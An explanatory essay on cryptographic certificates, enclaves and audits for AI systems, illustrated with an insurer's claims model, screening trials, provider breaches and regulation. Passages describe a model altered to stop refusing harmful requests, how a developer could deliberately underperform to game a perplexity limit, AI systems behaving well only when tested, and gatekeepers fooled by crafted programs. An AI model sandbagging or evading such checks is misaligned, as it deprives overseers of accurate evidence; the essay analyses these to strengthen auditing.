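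People who use a model's answers to diagnose patients can be less accurate than the model itself. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which the language model GPT-4 scored 92% on written diagnostic cases, while doctors who could consult it scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%. The difference between the two groups of doctors could easily be chance. GPT-4 is an old model and this was a single trial, but a certificate for the 92% would have been a poor guide to how much the model helped.

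Human review may also correct less than people expect. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors had a say in who joined the programme, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Among patients with similar scores, picking at random would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted chronic illnesses would have given 26.9%.

Breast screening has some of the best evidence on how people and AI work together, and the results depend on the setting. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, radiologists read 758 examinations, half of which showed cancer. They caught 81% of the cancers without AI and 75% with it. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had caught without it and caught 16 they had missed. They also raised fewer false alarms with AI, clearing 86% of healthy women instead of 67%. The set had a far higher share of cancers than real screening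 does, and the AI was calibrated for real screening, so these figures don't predict what would happen in a clinic.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that tested AI in an actual screening programme. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to ordinary or AI-supported screening. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, AI helped to detect cancers and sorted the scans for reading by one radiologist or two.

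| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The increase in the share of cancers caught was statistically significant. Cancers that appear between screenings matter more to patients, because screening failed to catch them in time. They were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the difference may be due to chance. The researchers had designed the trial to rule out a rise of 20% or more, and it did. This suggests that AI-supported screening is not much worse on this outcome, but does not establish that it is better.

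The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez notes, or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have made the woman ill. Some of the extra cancers found with AI could be of that kind, and treating those would do harm. Measuring deaths and overdiagnosis would take longer and probably require more women.

A developer could have certified the AI's accuracy on stored scans without involving any radiologists or patients. The trial took far more work and did not measure the most important outcome, but it did measure what happened to women when clinics used the system.

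### When a narrow certificate helps and when it misleads

Defenders of certificates accept most of this. Bicakci describes the claim behind attested grant evaluation as "deliberately narrow" but argues that it is still useful, because applicants and auditors can check one part of the process that they would otherwise have to take on trust. Bias analyses and human panels can then address the quality of the decisions. Outsiders can find out if a company's narrow claim is false, but they cannot test the usual alternative, a broad assurance such as "our model is safe for patients".

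This is a good reply when the certified fact is the one in dispute. A customer who suspects the insurer used a harsher model on their claim needs to know which model ran, and a proof of inference can show this. The reply also holds when other evidence covers the remaining steps. If a hospital could prove that it runs the same version of the AI that the Swedish trial tested, it would have better reason to expect similar results, provided its patients and radiologists were also similar.

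The reply fails when people mistake the narrow claim for the broad one. Jin and colleagues expect that most casual users will not judge a guardrail's quality for themselves, and that proofs will help honest developers win users. Proofs could also help a developer with a poor guardrail win users. Jin and colleagues suggest that users demand proofs only for guardrails that the research community considers best practice. This helps if such a consensus exists and users know about it.

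The insurer could mislead the public without lying. It could use the table to certify that precision and true-positive rates are equal for the two groups, then advertise its model as "cryptographically verified to be fair". Someone whose claim was wrongly denied might give up on an appeal because of that advertisement. That person would have been better off without the certificate, even though it was accurate.

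A certificate can also do harm by replacing other checks. If hospitals had accepted proof of accurate cost predictions and refused researchers access to patients' records, the bias against Black patients might have gone unnoticed. A regulator can avoid this by using the certificate alongside its inspection powers and keeping the right to ask for measures that nobody thought of at the start.

Kaur argues that a developer whose model gives no harmful answers in 520 tests should report that the failure rate could be as high as 0.57%, or about one in 174, and not just that it saw no failures. A proof can cover this upper limit as easily as the failure count, because the limit is a simple calculation from the number of tests and failures.

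## Who could use such certificates, and for what?

A narrow certificate is most useful to someone whose dispute depends on the certified fact, and different people dispute different facts about the same system.

| User | Claim to check | Certificate that fits | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | "The model you paid for answered." | Proof of inference, or an attestation that includes a hash of the weights | Whether the answer is right |
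| Customer | "We did not keep your data." | Attestation of the software that handles the data | Whether that software has a flaw |
| Rightsholder | "Your book is not in our training data." | Proof about the committed data, linked to a proof of training | Whether an altered copy is there |
| Court | "This version decided the case." | A certificate made at the time of the decision | Whether the decision caused the harm |
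| Regulator | "The system meets its legal duties." | Proofs of the parts that are computations | The other parts |
| Rival company or state | "We stayed within the agreed limit." | Proof of training with a running total | Whether there were undeclared runs |

### Customers

The insurer is also a customer when it rents a language model. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* describes how an intruder replaced the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the company's servers with a publicly available copy that someone had altered to stop it refusing harmful requests. The altered copy answered customers for about 53 hours. It did as well as the original on two tests of ability, but it refused only one of 100 harmful prompts, while the original had refused 98 of them.

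An insurer that tested the service with medical exam questions would not have noticed the alteration. A proof of inference could have revealed it, since the original weights are public and anyone can compute the commitment that the proofs should match. Detection would still have depended on which requests were checked, because FlashProve's default check covers only the first token of an answer. On an ordinary request, the altered copy probably begins with the same token as the original, so an intruder who didn't change the proving software might have passed many spot checks.

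The insurer also wants to know that nobody keeps the patients' files it sends. Many providers offer zero data retention, a promise not to store prompts or answers after processing them. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) points out that such terms state a policy but give users no evidence that the software enforces it. A proof of inference doesn't help here, because a provider can prove that it ran the right model on a file and still keep a copy.

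The security company Dragos tested such promises by sending about two million prompts to AI services, as Moore (2026) reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks*. Each prompt contained a unique web link and a unique key to an empty Amazon cloud account, so anyone who used the key must have got it from that prompt.

The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that intruders had broken into three providers, one of them in mid-July, and that none of the three knew until Dragos told them. Some of the stolen prompts carried the zero-retention flag. It also reports that, separately, a Chinese AI laboratory, which Dragos does not name, opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt,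 somebody posted its link in a workplace chat, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes.

OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many providers, reacted within days. It announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's service for one model), some of them as a precaution. The Chinese company MiniMax then said that its security system had extracted web links from some forwarded requests, including zero-retention ones, and had opened some of the links. According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), MiniMax switched the system off for those requests and found no other disclosure to third parties in the requests it checked.

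If somebody uses a key planted in a prompt, somebody has read that prompt, but the provider may have a copy even if nobody uses the key.

An enclave can give customers evidence before they send anything. A customer can check that the attested code never stores files, then encrypt a file so that only that code can read it. In the largest of the three thefts, the intruder took even prompts that the provider had rejected before a model ran, which suggests that the intruder copied traffic where it first arrived. The intruder could not have read a file encrypted for an enclave at that point.

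This protection also failed in November. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that a provider selling only enclave-based inference was apparently among the three that OpenRouter dropped. The breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave. To guard against this, the insurer would have to check the attestation every time and refuse to send the file if the check failed.

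Another provider, NEAR AI, was using the enclave, but the software inside it had a flaw. Its *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that an intruder could have observed requests while the server processed them, including requests in confidential mode. A valid attestation would not have warned customers, because it identifies the software that was loaded without showing whether that software has flaws. Miller says that a company that reviews NEAR AI's published code had noticed part of the weakness in August but missed the steps that the attacker used.

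### Rightsholders

Suppose a publisher suspects that a developer trained its model on the publisher's medical textbooks. A developer that has committed to its training data can prove that a given passage is absent:

1. It hashes every passage in the data, sorts the hashes, and commits to the sorted list.
2. It hashes the publisher's passage.
3. It proves that the list is in order and that two neighbouring entries lie on either side of that hash.

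If the sorted list is 17, 42 and 80 and the publisher's passage hashes to 55, the developer points to the neighbours 42 and 80. The hash would have to fall between them, so the passage isn't in the list. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer can show that such neighbours exist without revealing them.

This method finds only exact matches. Checking short, overlapping passages makes it harder to evade. A 200,000-word textbook contains 199,951 runs of 50 consecutive words, and one match would suggest copying, unless the same words also appear elsewhere, such as in a quotation. A developer could still avoid detection by changing every fiftieth word. ZkAudit's copyright audit looks for close resemblance instead, but someone has to set the similarity threshold.

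Connecting the list to the model requires a proof of training, which nobody can yet produce for a leading language model trained from scratch.

A developer that did use the books has no reason to volunteer any of this, so the publisher needs a law or court order that requires it. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. If they also had to publish a commitment to the data with the summary, a court could later order a proof about one book and know that the developer had not edited the dataset for the trial. The court would still have to decide whether the training was lawful, which may depend on a licence or an exception in copyright law.

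### Courts

Suppose a patient sues an insurer in November over a claim denied in March, and the insurer has changed its model twice since the denial. The insurer's records show which version made the decision, but the insurer could have edited them. A certificate issued with the denial and recorded in a public log would link the patient's file and the decision to one committed model.

The court would also need the file, and a provider that keeps no data can't supply it. Later proof is still possible if the insurer or the patient keeps the file and the random number used in its commitment. The provider then needs to keep only the commitment.

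Certificates could also help a court divide blame among a model's developer, the company that served it and an intruder. Suppose the altered copy of DeepSeek's model had given someone dangerous instructions on 9 November. An attestation that included a hash of the loaded weights would show that the original model did not produce those instructions.

A record of what a model wrote does not show what happened next. If an insurer's AI agent wrote "cancel the payment" and a pharmacy was never paid, a court would need the payment system's own records to tell whether the agent's message or a clerk's mistake stopped the transfer. The court would also have to judge whether the insurer was careless in letting the agent cancel payments.

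### Regulators and the EU AI Act

According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already subject to safety laws, such as medical devices. An amendment adopted in 2026 postponed the rules to these dates. The list of sensitive uses includes assessing risk and setting prices for health insurance, but a private insurer's claims model may fall outside it.

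*Requirements for high-risk AI systems* sets out the Act's seven requirements. In the insurer's case, each has a part that could be a computation and a part that could not:

| Requirement | What the insurer could prove | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | The committed model passed every test in the risk plan | Whether the plan covers the risks that matter |
| Data governance | 12% of the patients in the training data are over 70 | Whether that represents the people it insures |
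| Technical documentation | The file describes the model with this hash | Whether the description is true and complete |
| Record-keeping | Nobody has changed the log since the day it was made | Whether the log records the right events |
| Transparency to deployers | The error rates in the instructions match the certified ones | Whether the staff who use the system understand them |
| Human oversight | A doctor signed every denial of a bill above $10,000 | Whether the doctor read the file |
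| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The model agreed with doctors in 95% of the test cases | Whether 95% is enough, and whether attackers can get in |

The Act also ties compliance to a system's intended purpose and to the generally acknowledged state of the art, and neither is a number.

Before the insurer can prove that its model is accurate enough, someone has to choose a measure of accuracy and a threshold. In the EU, that is largely left to harmonised standards, because the law presumes that a system built to those standards complies. European Parliament Research reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the requested standards, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

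Radoslavov, in *ZKAP*, proposes translating legal duties into polynomial constraints, which are equations that a proof system can check. The doctor's signature in the table shows how this could work. Let *d* be 1 if the insurer denied the claim, *b* be 1 if the bill was above $10,000, and *s* be 1 if a doctor signed the denial. Each is 0 otherwise. The rule is then

*d* × *b* × (1 − *s*) = 0

If an insurer denies a large bill without a doctor's signature, the product is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, not the required 0, so the insurer could not prove that it followed the rule. But the equation also holds if a doctor signs 400 denials an hour without opening a file.

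Radoslavov leaves concepts such as reasonableness and proportionality to human interpretation. ZKAP has no working prototype and nobody has independently reviewed it, so it is useful mainly as an illustration of the idea.

### Proofs as input to an auditor's judgment

In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) went further and built a working software framework, ZKMLOps. It runs audits with different proof systems and stores the files each one needs. In their example, a bank must show an auditing company that its credit scores come from the approved model. The bank proves that this model gave a particular score to an input from a set the regulator approved.

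A published hash covers the model's equations, its rounded weights and the look-up tables, so any change to these, even a recalibration, invalidates the earlier proofs. A bank that updates its model weekly would therefore need a new approval every week.

Even with a valid proof, the auditor still has to establish where the approved inputs came from, whether the proved statement matches the legal requirement, and whether the bank runs the approved model. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this last problem the deployment integrity gap. They cite Volkswagen, whose cars ran software that behaved differently during emissions tests than on the road. Runtime attestation, or a log that ties each real decision to the published hash, could close the gap.

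The framework's computing time explains why Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand, in which an auditor asks about a single decision. Proving one score from a small credit model with 7,800 parameters took about 0.74 seconds, and checking the proof took 0.15 seconds. Computing the same score without a proof took about seven millionths of a second. The extra time hardly matters for one disputed loan, but proving a million scores in a row would take more than eight days. The auditor doesn't have to be present when the bank makes a proof and can check it again months later.

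For large volumes, the paper recommends either enclaves or proofs for a random sample of answers. In its test of a simpler model, proving one answer in 1,000 reduced the average time per answer to 1.5 milliseconds. The paper describes this as a reduction of four orders of magnitude compared with proving every answer, but its figures give a factor of about 400. The test stream had only 300 inputs, so a run at that rate had about a 74% chance of proving no answers. A regulator should fix the number of sampled decisions as well as the rate.

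The example audit relies on elliptic curves. Scaramuzza and colleagues accept the risk that a quantum computer could eventually break them, because a bank's audit matters for only five to ten years. That reasoning has looked weaker since Anthropic and OpenAI's disclosure in December 2026. ZKMLOps can rerun an audit with a hash-based proof system if the bank still has the model and the inputs.

### New York's law on hiring tools

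New York City has tried to govern automated hiring and promotion decisions through a published statistic. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

The main figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

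Suppose 250 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 100 of the men and 60 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. US federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish the 0.75, keep using the tool, and still comply.

The impact ratio is about as easy to certify as any legal measure could be, because the proof needs the same counts as one for the demographic parity gap. But the law's main problems were that few employers published audits and that outsiders could not tell which employers had to. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) looked for published audits from 391 employers and found 18. They could not tell how many of the other 373 had broken the law, because the law covers only tools that largely replace human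 discretion, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does.

The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found problems at the city agency that enforces the law. The agency had received two complaints in two years. It had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. When the auditors phoned the city's helpline about hiring tools, three-quarters of their calls did not reach the agency.

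A proof would have cured few of these failings:

- **Missing audits:** an employer that publishes nothing would not publish a proof either. The summaries already contain only totals, so secrecy is unlikely to be the main obstacle.
- **Unclear scope:** no computation on the tool shows how much weight a manager gives to its score.
- **Weak enforcement:** a public register of certificates would make it easier to see who had filed one. The agency would still need to find out which employers use such tools.
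- **The wrong tool or the wrong sums:** here a proof would help. It could show that the auditor calculated the ratio correctly and, with certificates for later decisions, that the employer still uses the tool that the auditor tested.

New York lacked an agency that looked for missing audits and a rule that employers could not avoid by how they interpreted it. Neither Wright and colleagues nor the comptroller identified calculation errors as the main problem. A regulator that wanted to use certificates would first need such an agency and such a rule.

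### Rival developers and states

AI companies and governments may also want to check that others are keeping to an agreed limit. Inspectors from a rival could learn trade secrets, which makes zero-knowledge proofs attractive. For example, the running total that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose could show that a declared training run stayed below a limit, but it could not rule out undeclared runs.

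In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to set the limits. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss, so it is 4 in the earlier example, where the average loss per token was log 4. Better models have lower perplexity, so each limit would be a minimum perplexity.

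A developer could use a system like *zkLLMPoT* to prove that its model's perplexity on an auditor's fresh text was at least 4, without revealing the exact figure. Companies that do not want competitors to know how far ahead they are might accept such a check.

Developers usually try to do well on tests, but here a developer would benefit from doing badly. It could halve every probability that its model gives and spread the other half evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Its perplexity would roughly double. The tokens' ranking by probability would stay the same, and the developer's staff could undo the change with simple arithmetic. The certificate would still be valid, and the model would be just as capable. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), also objects that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable.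 Rules for calculating the probabilities would stop the crudest tricks, but they would not stop the developer from training a model to do badly on texts like the auditor's.

Promises to wait are even harder to certify. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving capabilities. A dated commitment to the finished weights could show when the 14 days began, and attestations could show when approved research jobs started, but a job run outside the attested machines would leave no such record.

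To show that it had not begun the large training run, Anthropic would have to account for the work of all its chips. Smaller experiments would continue during the delay, so the chips would not all be idle, and inspectors would need evidence of what each job was. Certificates could supply some of that evidence. For example, a running total in each job's proof could show that the job was too small to be the postponed run. Inspectors would also have to check that the company had not split that run into many small jobs.

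## What else does a safety claim need?

A safety claim also depends on what certificates leave unproved, and researchers disagree about how to address it. Some hope proofs can take over most of an auditor's work, while others see a proof as one piece of the auditor's evidence. Advocates of stronger audits want deeper access to companies first. Supporters of "guaranteed safe AI" hope to prove safety itself, relative to a mathematical model of the world.

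### Can proofs replace the auditor?

Human audits are slow and expensive. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which argues for more of them, loosely estimates that a basic audit of one leading AI system would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and continuous oversight of a company several million dollars a year. Auditors also learn secrets that they could leak. The company under audit often pays them, and even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, they may hope for more work from it. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries.

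A proof is equally valid whoever pays for it, and thousands of people can check it without learning the company's secrets. ZkAudit's designers call such audits "trustless", but an auditor must still name the function that the developer must compute. If the insurer chose the function, the test cases and the pass mark, its conflict of interest would just move to an earlier stage. Reuel and colleagues warn more generally against relying on technical fixes alone for problems that are often about values.

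A proof can therefore replace an auditor's word that a calculation is correct, but not the auditor's judgment about what to calculate. ZKMLOps assumes this division, with a human auditor interpreting the proofs. *AViD Workshop 2026* also concludes that meaningful assurance will probably have to combine cryptography, hardware and outside measurement, because each can fail in a different way. For example, sensor readings of a data centre's power use are too coarse to identify a model, but they could expose a centre running at full power while its signed logs showed idle chips.

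### Auditing the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* came from AVERI, the institute that later tested Google's model in an enclave. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI. He was also the lead author of the 2020 report on verifiable claims.

The AVERI proposal is to audit companies as a whole, because a sound component can be part of an unsafe organisation. Auditors who tested only the insurer's model, for instance, would not find out that the insurer pays its reviewers by the number of cases they close. The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how far they can rely on an audit:

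| Level | What the auditors get | What they can detect | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months of queries to several versions of a system, and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in the documents | Anything the company hides |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of partial access to the system's internals, with internal records and staff interviews | Negligence, and test results that the company picked because they looked good | Problems in areas they didn't sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
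| AAL-3, high | Years of full access to all models, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, or collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access for several independent teams, with surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating, and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

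The last entry in the table became a practical concern in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found flaws in widely used cryptography.

In January 2026 the authors considered AAL-1 achievable and recommended it as the minimum for leading AI systems. They set AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They thought that with significant investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they were very uncertain about both dates.

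Certificates appear mainly at the upper levels. AAL-3 calls for proofs of training, and AAL-4 for hardware attestation, backed by laboratory tests that destroy sample chips to look for tampering. Auditors already have the most access at these levels, so cryptography adds to that access instead of replacing it. It could also help at AAL-2, where auditors use statistical signatures to check that the model they tested is the one in use. A proof of inference would be stronger evidence.

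Under the proposal, each finding also lists the conditions it rests on, and auditors downgrade it when one of them changes. They would review slow-changing things such as a company's safety culture once or twice a year, respond to events such as a new release, and monitor a model's behaviour automatically. A finding about the insurer could list the hash of its model, the current appeal procedure and the mix of claims. A new hash would suspend the finding at once. The other two conditions need their own monitoring, because changes in them would not change the hash.

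### What auditors learn from different kinds of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access. In the insurer's case they would work like this:

- **Black-box:** the auditor submits claims and sees the decisions.
- **Grey-box:** the auditor also sees some internal information, such as the probability behind each decision.
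- **White-box:** the auditor can examine the weights and every step of the calculation, and can train the model further.
- **Outside-the-box:** the auditor sees the training data, the documentation, the company's own test results and the details of how staff use the model.

A model has far too many possible inputs for an auditor to try them all, so a black-box audit depends on guessing which ones matter and can miss backdoors and unusual failures. It also treats the system as one block, so an auditor can't tell whether the model behaves well or a filter blocks its bad answers. And a model can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased.

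With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which small changes to a patient's file would turn an approval into a denial, instead of searching by trial and error. The auditor can also train a chatbot a little further to see whether it still has dangerous knowledge that it normally refuses to share. Outside-the-box access helps the auditor trace a fault to its source, such as past decisions that the insurer used as training data.

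A company can give auditors white-box access without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors can run any test on the company's system but cannot copy its weights.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It works on any kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access, and shows how the system behaves in practice. That last advantage depends on the auditor and the public getting the same system, which a certificate can show.

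A verifier can learn less from a zero-knowledge proof alone than from black-box access. The proof covers only one question, chosen in advance, and the verifier can't follow up a surprising result with a new query. The best argument for putting access first is that auditors need it to discover which claims are worth certifying, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they found the bias in the hospital's risk scores.

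### Proving safety relative to a model of the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, doubt that testing can ever be enough for the most dangerous systems. Testers may overlook a failure, and a system might behave well only when it recognises a test. They propose to prove safety instead, using three components:

- **A world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. For the insurer, it would describe whether a patient appeals a denial, pays for the treatment or goes without, and how waiting affects each illness.
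- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable. It might require that the chance of a denial causing serious harm is below 1 in 10,000.
- **A verifier** produces a proof, or at least a reliable upper limit on the risk, that the AI system meets the specification in the world model.

The world model allows a proof to cover what happens to the patient, and not just the model's decision.

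The world model may be wrong. If it assumes that almost every patient with a wrongly denied claim will appeal, and in reality half of them give up, the proof will be valid but the patients will not be safe. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the model can include uncertainty about its assumptions. Suppose the share of patients who give up is known only to be between 10% and 60%. If 2% of those who give up suffer serious harm, then 1,000 wrong denials will seriously harm between 2 and 12 patients. A proof that covers the whole range guarantees only that no more than 12 will be seriously harmed, but it holds wherever in the range the true share lies.

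They also show how errors in the world model weaken a guarantee over time. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, then a system that meets the specification in the model for *n* steps will meet it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in 1,000 and there is one step per day, the guarantee falls to 69% after a year. The value of ε has to come from evidence about the world, and no proof about the AI system can supply it.

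Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* uses the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, to show what a proof about software leaves out. Its engineers used formal verification to check that the onboard software had no internal bugs. They had no such proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of it.

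*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit so others can check them. Engineers can also monitor a running system and switch to a simpler backup when the model no longer matches reality. In the comments, a critic asks how anyone would build a reliable model of human psychology. The insurer would face this question too, because its world model would have to predict what patients, doctors and reviewers do.

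Specifications are just as hard to get right. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers routinely write them for well-defined tasks, such as keeping a robot from colliding with things, but that "harm" is vague. They add that whether a chatbot's advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the world. Someone who formalised the insurer's specification could also repeat the mistake of using cost as a proxy for need, and the verifier would then prove the wrong property.

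The 2024 paper lists Dalrymple's institution as ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds work in this area. The agency's programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that by May 2026 timely international agreement on this had become less likely, and the programme had moved £18 million into verification tools. Ammann expects that as AI takes over finding proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. Proponents and critics therefore agree about where the weak points are, but disagree about how much they can be strengthened by better tools.

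They also agree that verified software is worth having. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds broadly welcomed such work but did not consider it a substitute for AI safety research. Formal verification suits the insurer's payment system much better than it suits the effects of a denial.

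### Limits on proving safety in general

Several papers from 2026 show that no method can prove or disprove the safety of every possible system. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a result by Agarwal on checking whether a system has a given alignment property on all possible inputs. The problem is NP-hard for simple neural networks, so no known method is fast in every case. For systems that can run any program, it is undecidable, so no method can always give the right answer in finite time.

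*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that no general verifier can be sound, complete and fast at once. A sound verifier never approves an unsafe system, and a complete one approves every safe system. Certificate designers usually give up completeness, as Azkaban's did by using cautious ranges.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studied a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI agent and decides which ones may run. One such program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe only if no such number exists, as Goldbach's conjecture states, and the conjecture was still an open problem when the paper appeared. Watching the program run would eventually reveal any violation but could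 never show that none will occur. Pérez-Acle proved that no set of checkable rules can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one.

Under the theorem, a gatekeeper can still accept only programs of a simple form known to be safe, limit how long a program may run, demand a proof with each program, or block the forbidden action when a program attempts it. Suppose the insurer's agent must never cancel a pharmacy payment without a doctor's approval. The payment system can reject any cancellation that lacks a doctor's signature, so nobody has to predict what every program the agent might write would do. An enclave can attest that this check was running.

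Ordinary programs rarely cause the difficulty. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs and found that about 1.6% of those whose status was clear were unsafe. Running each program for 128 steps exposed all the unsafe ones. But for any gatekeeper that did not run programs for the full time limit, Pérez-Acle could write a program that fooled it, and so could a developer who wanted to cheat.

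*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) draws a broader conclusion than its proof supports. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Hasan shows that beyond some level of complexity, a verifier cannot prove the combined statement that a behaviour follows the policy and is that complex. The paper concludes that the verifier cannot certify all such behaviour as following the policy. But a verifier can prove that a behaviour follows the policy without proving how complex it is. If the policy requires a car to stop at least two metres from an obstacle, the verifier can check the recorded distance however complicated the scene is.

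None of these results affects proofs about a finished calculation, such as a proof of inference or a certified test score, and they still allow guarantees about limited systems. But they mean that some of the evidence for a safety claim about open-ended use must come from something other than a general proof.

### A safety argument for the insurer

Engineers in aviation and other high-risk industries write safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. The insurer's safety case could begin with this claim:

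> Over the next 12 months, deciding claims with this system will seriously harm no more customers than the doctors' reviews that it replaced.

The claim rests on six others:

| Sub-claim | Evidence that fits | What a certificate can add | What no certificate can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The approved system made the decisions | Proofs for a random sample, customers' copies of their decisions, and payment records | A link from each sampled decision to the approved model and code | Whether the customers are real and the list is complete |
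| It makes few serious errors | A test on fresh claims, with extra samples of rare and urgent treatments | Proof that the approved model got this score | Whether the doctors' verdicts are right, and whether next year's claims will be similar |
| The errors it counts are the ones that hurt patients | A study that follows patients' health after a denial | Proof that the study's sums are correct | Whether the measure has construct validity |
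| Staff and appeals correct wrong denials in time | Inspections, staff interviews, and calls to patients who never appealed | Signatures and dates on each review | Whether the reviewer read the file, and whether the patient could wait |
| The old reviews did at least as much harm | A trial that assigns claims at random to the old or the new system | Proof that the random assignment followed the rules | How each patient's health changed |
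| Someone will notice if any of this changes | Complaints, incident reports, and monitoring of the mix of claims | A warning when the model or software changes | Harm that nobody reports |

Certificates contribute most to the first two sub-claims, but the conclusion can depend more on the others. In the earlier insurer example, the model wrongly denies 20,000 claims a year, and 12,000 of those denials stand after appeals. If 2% of those lead to serious harm, the system seriously harms 240 patients a year. If the old reviews seriously harmed 300 a year, the main claim is true. With the longer appeal form, 18,400 wrong denials would stand and 368 patients would be seriously harmed. The main claim would then be false, even though every certificate would still be valid. To make up for the form, the insurer's model would need to make about 18% fewer wrong denials.

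The 2% is also an estimate. If researchers followed a random sample of 2,500 of the patients whose wrong denials stood and found that 2% came to serious harm, the margin of error would be about 0.55 percentage points. The true number of patients harmed each year could plausibly be from 174 to 306. Because that range extends above 300, the figure for the old reviews, the study would not quite establish the claim even if the 300 were exact, and the insurer would have to follow more patients.

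Complaints and incident reports can reveal failures that a test would probably miss because they are rare. Suppose the insurer decides a million claims a year, and one in 100,000 triggers a dangerous fault. A test on 10,000 fresh claims has only about a 10% chance of including such a case. A year of real use would include about ten. If one patient in five reported the problem, the regulator would have about an 86% chance of receiving at least one report.

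These reports arrive only after someone is harmed, and the sickest patients may be the least able to complain. A fall in complaints could mean that the model has improved or the insurer has made complaining harder. The regulator could find out which by phoning a random sample of patients whose claims the insurer denied. It could also give each person who complains a signed receipt, so the insurer couldn't quietly delete the record.

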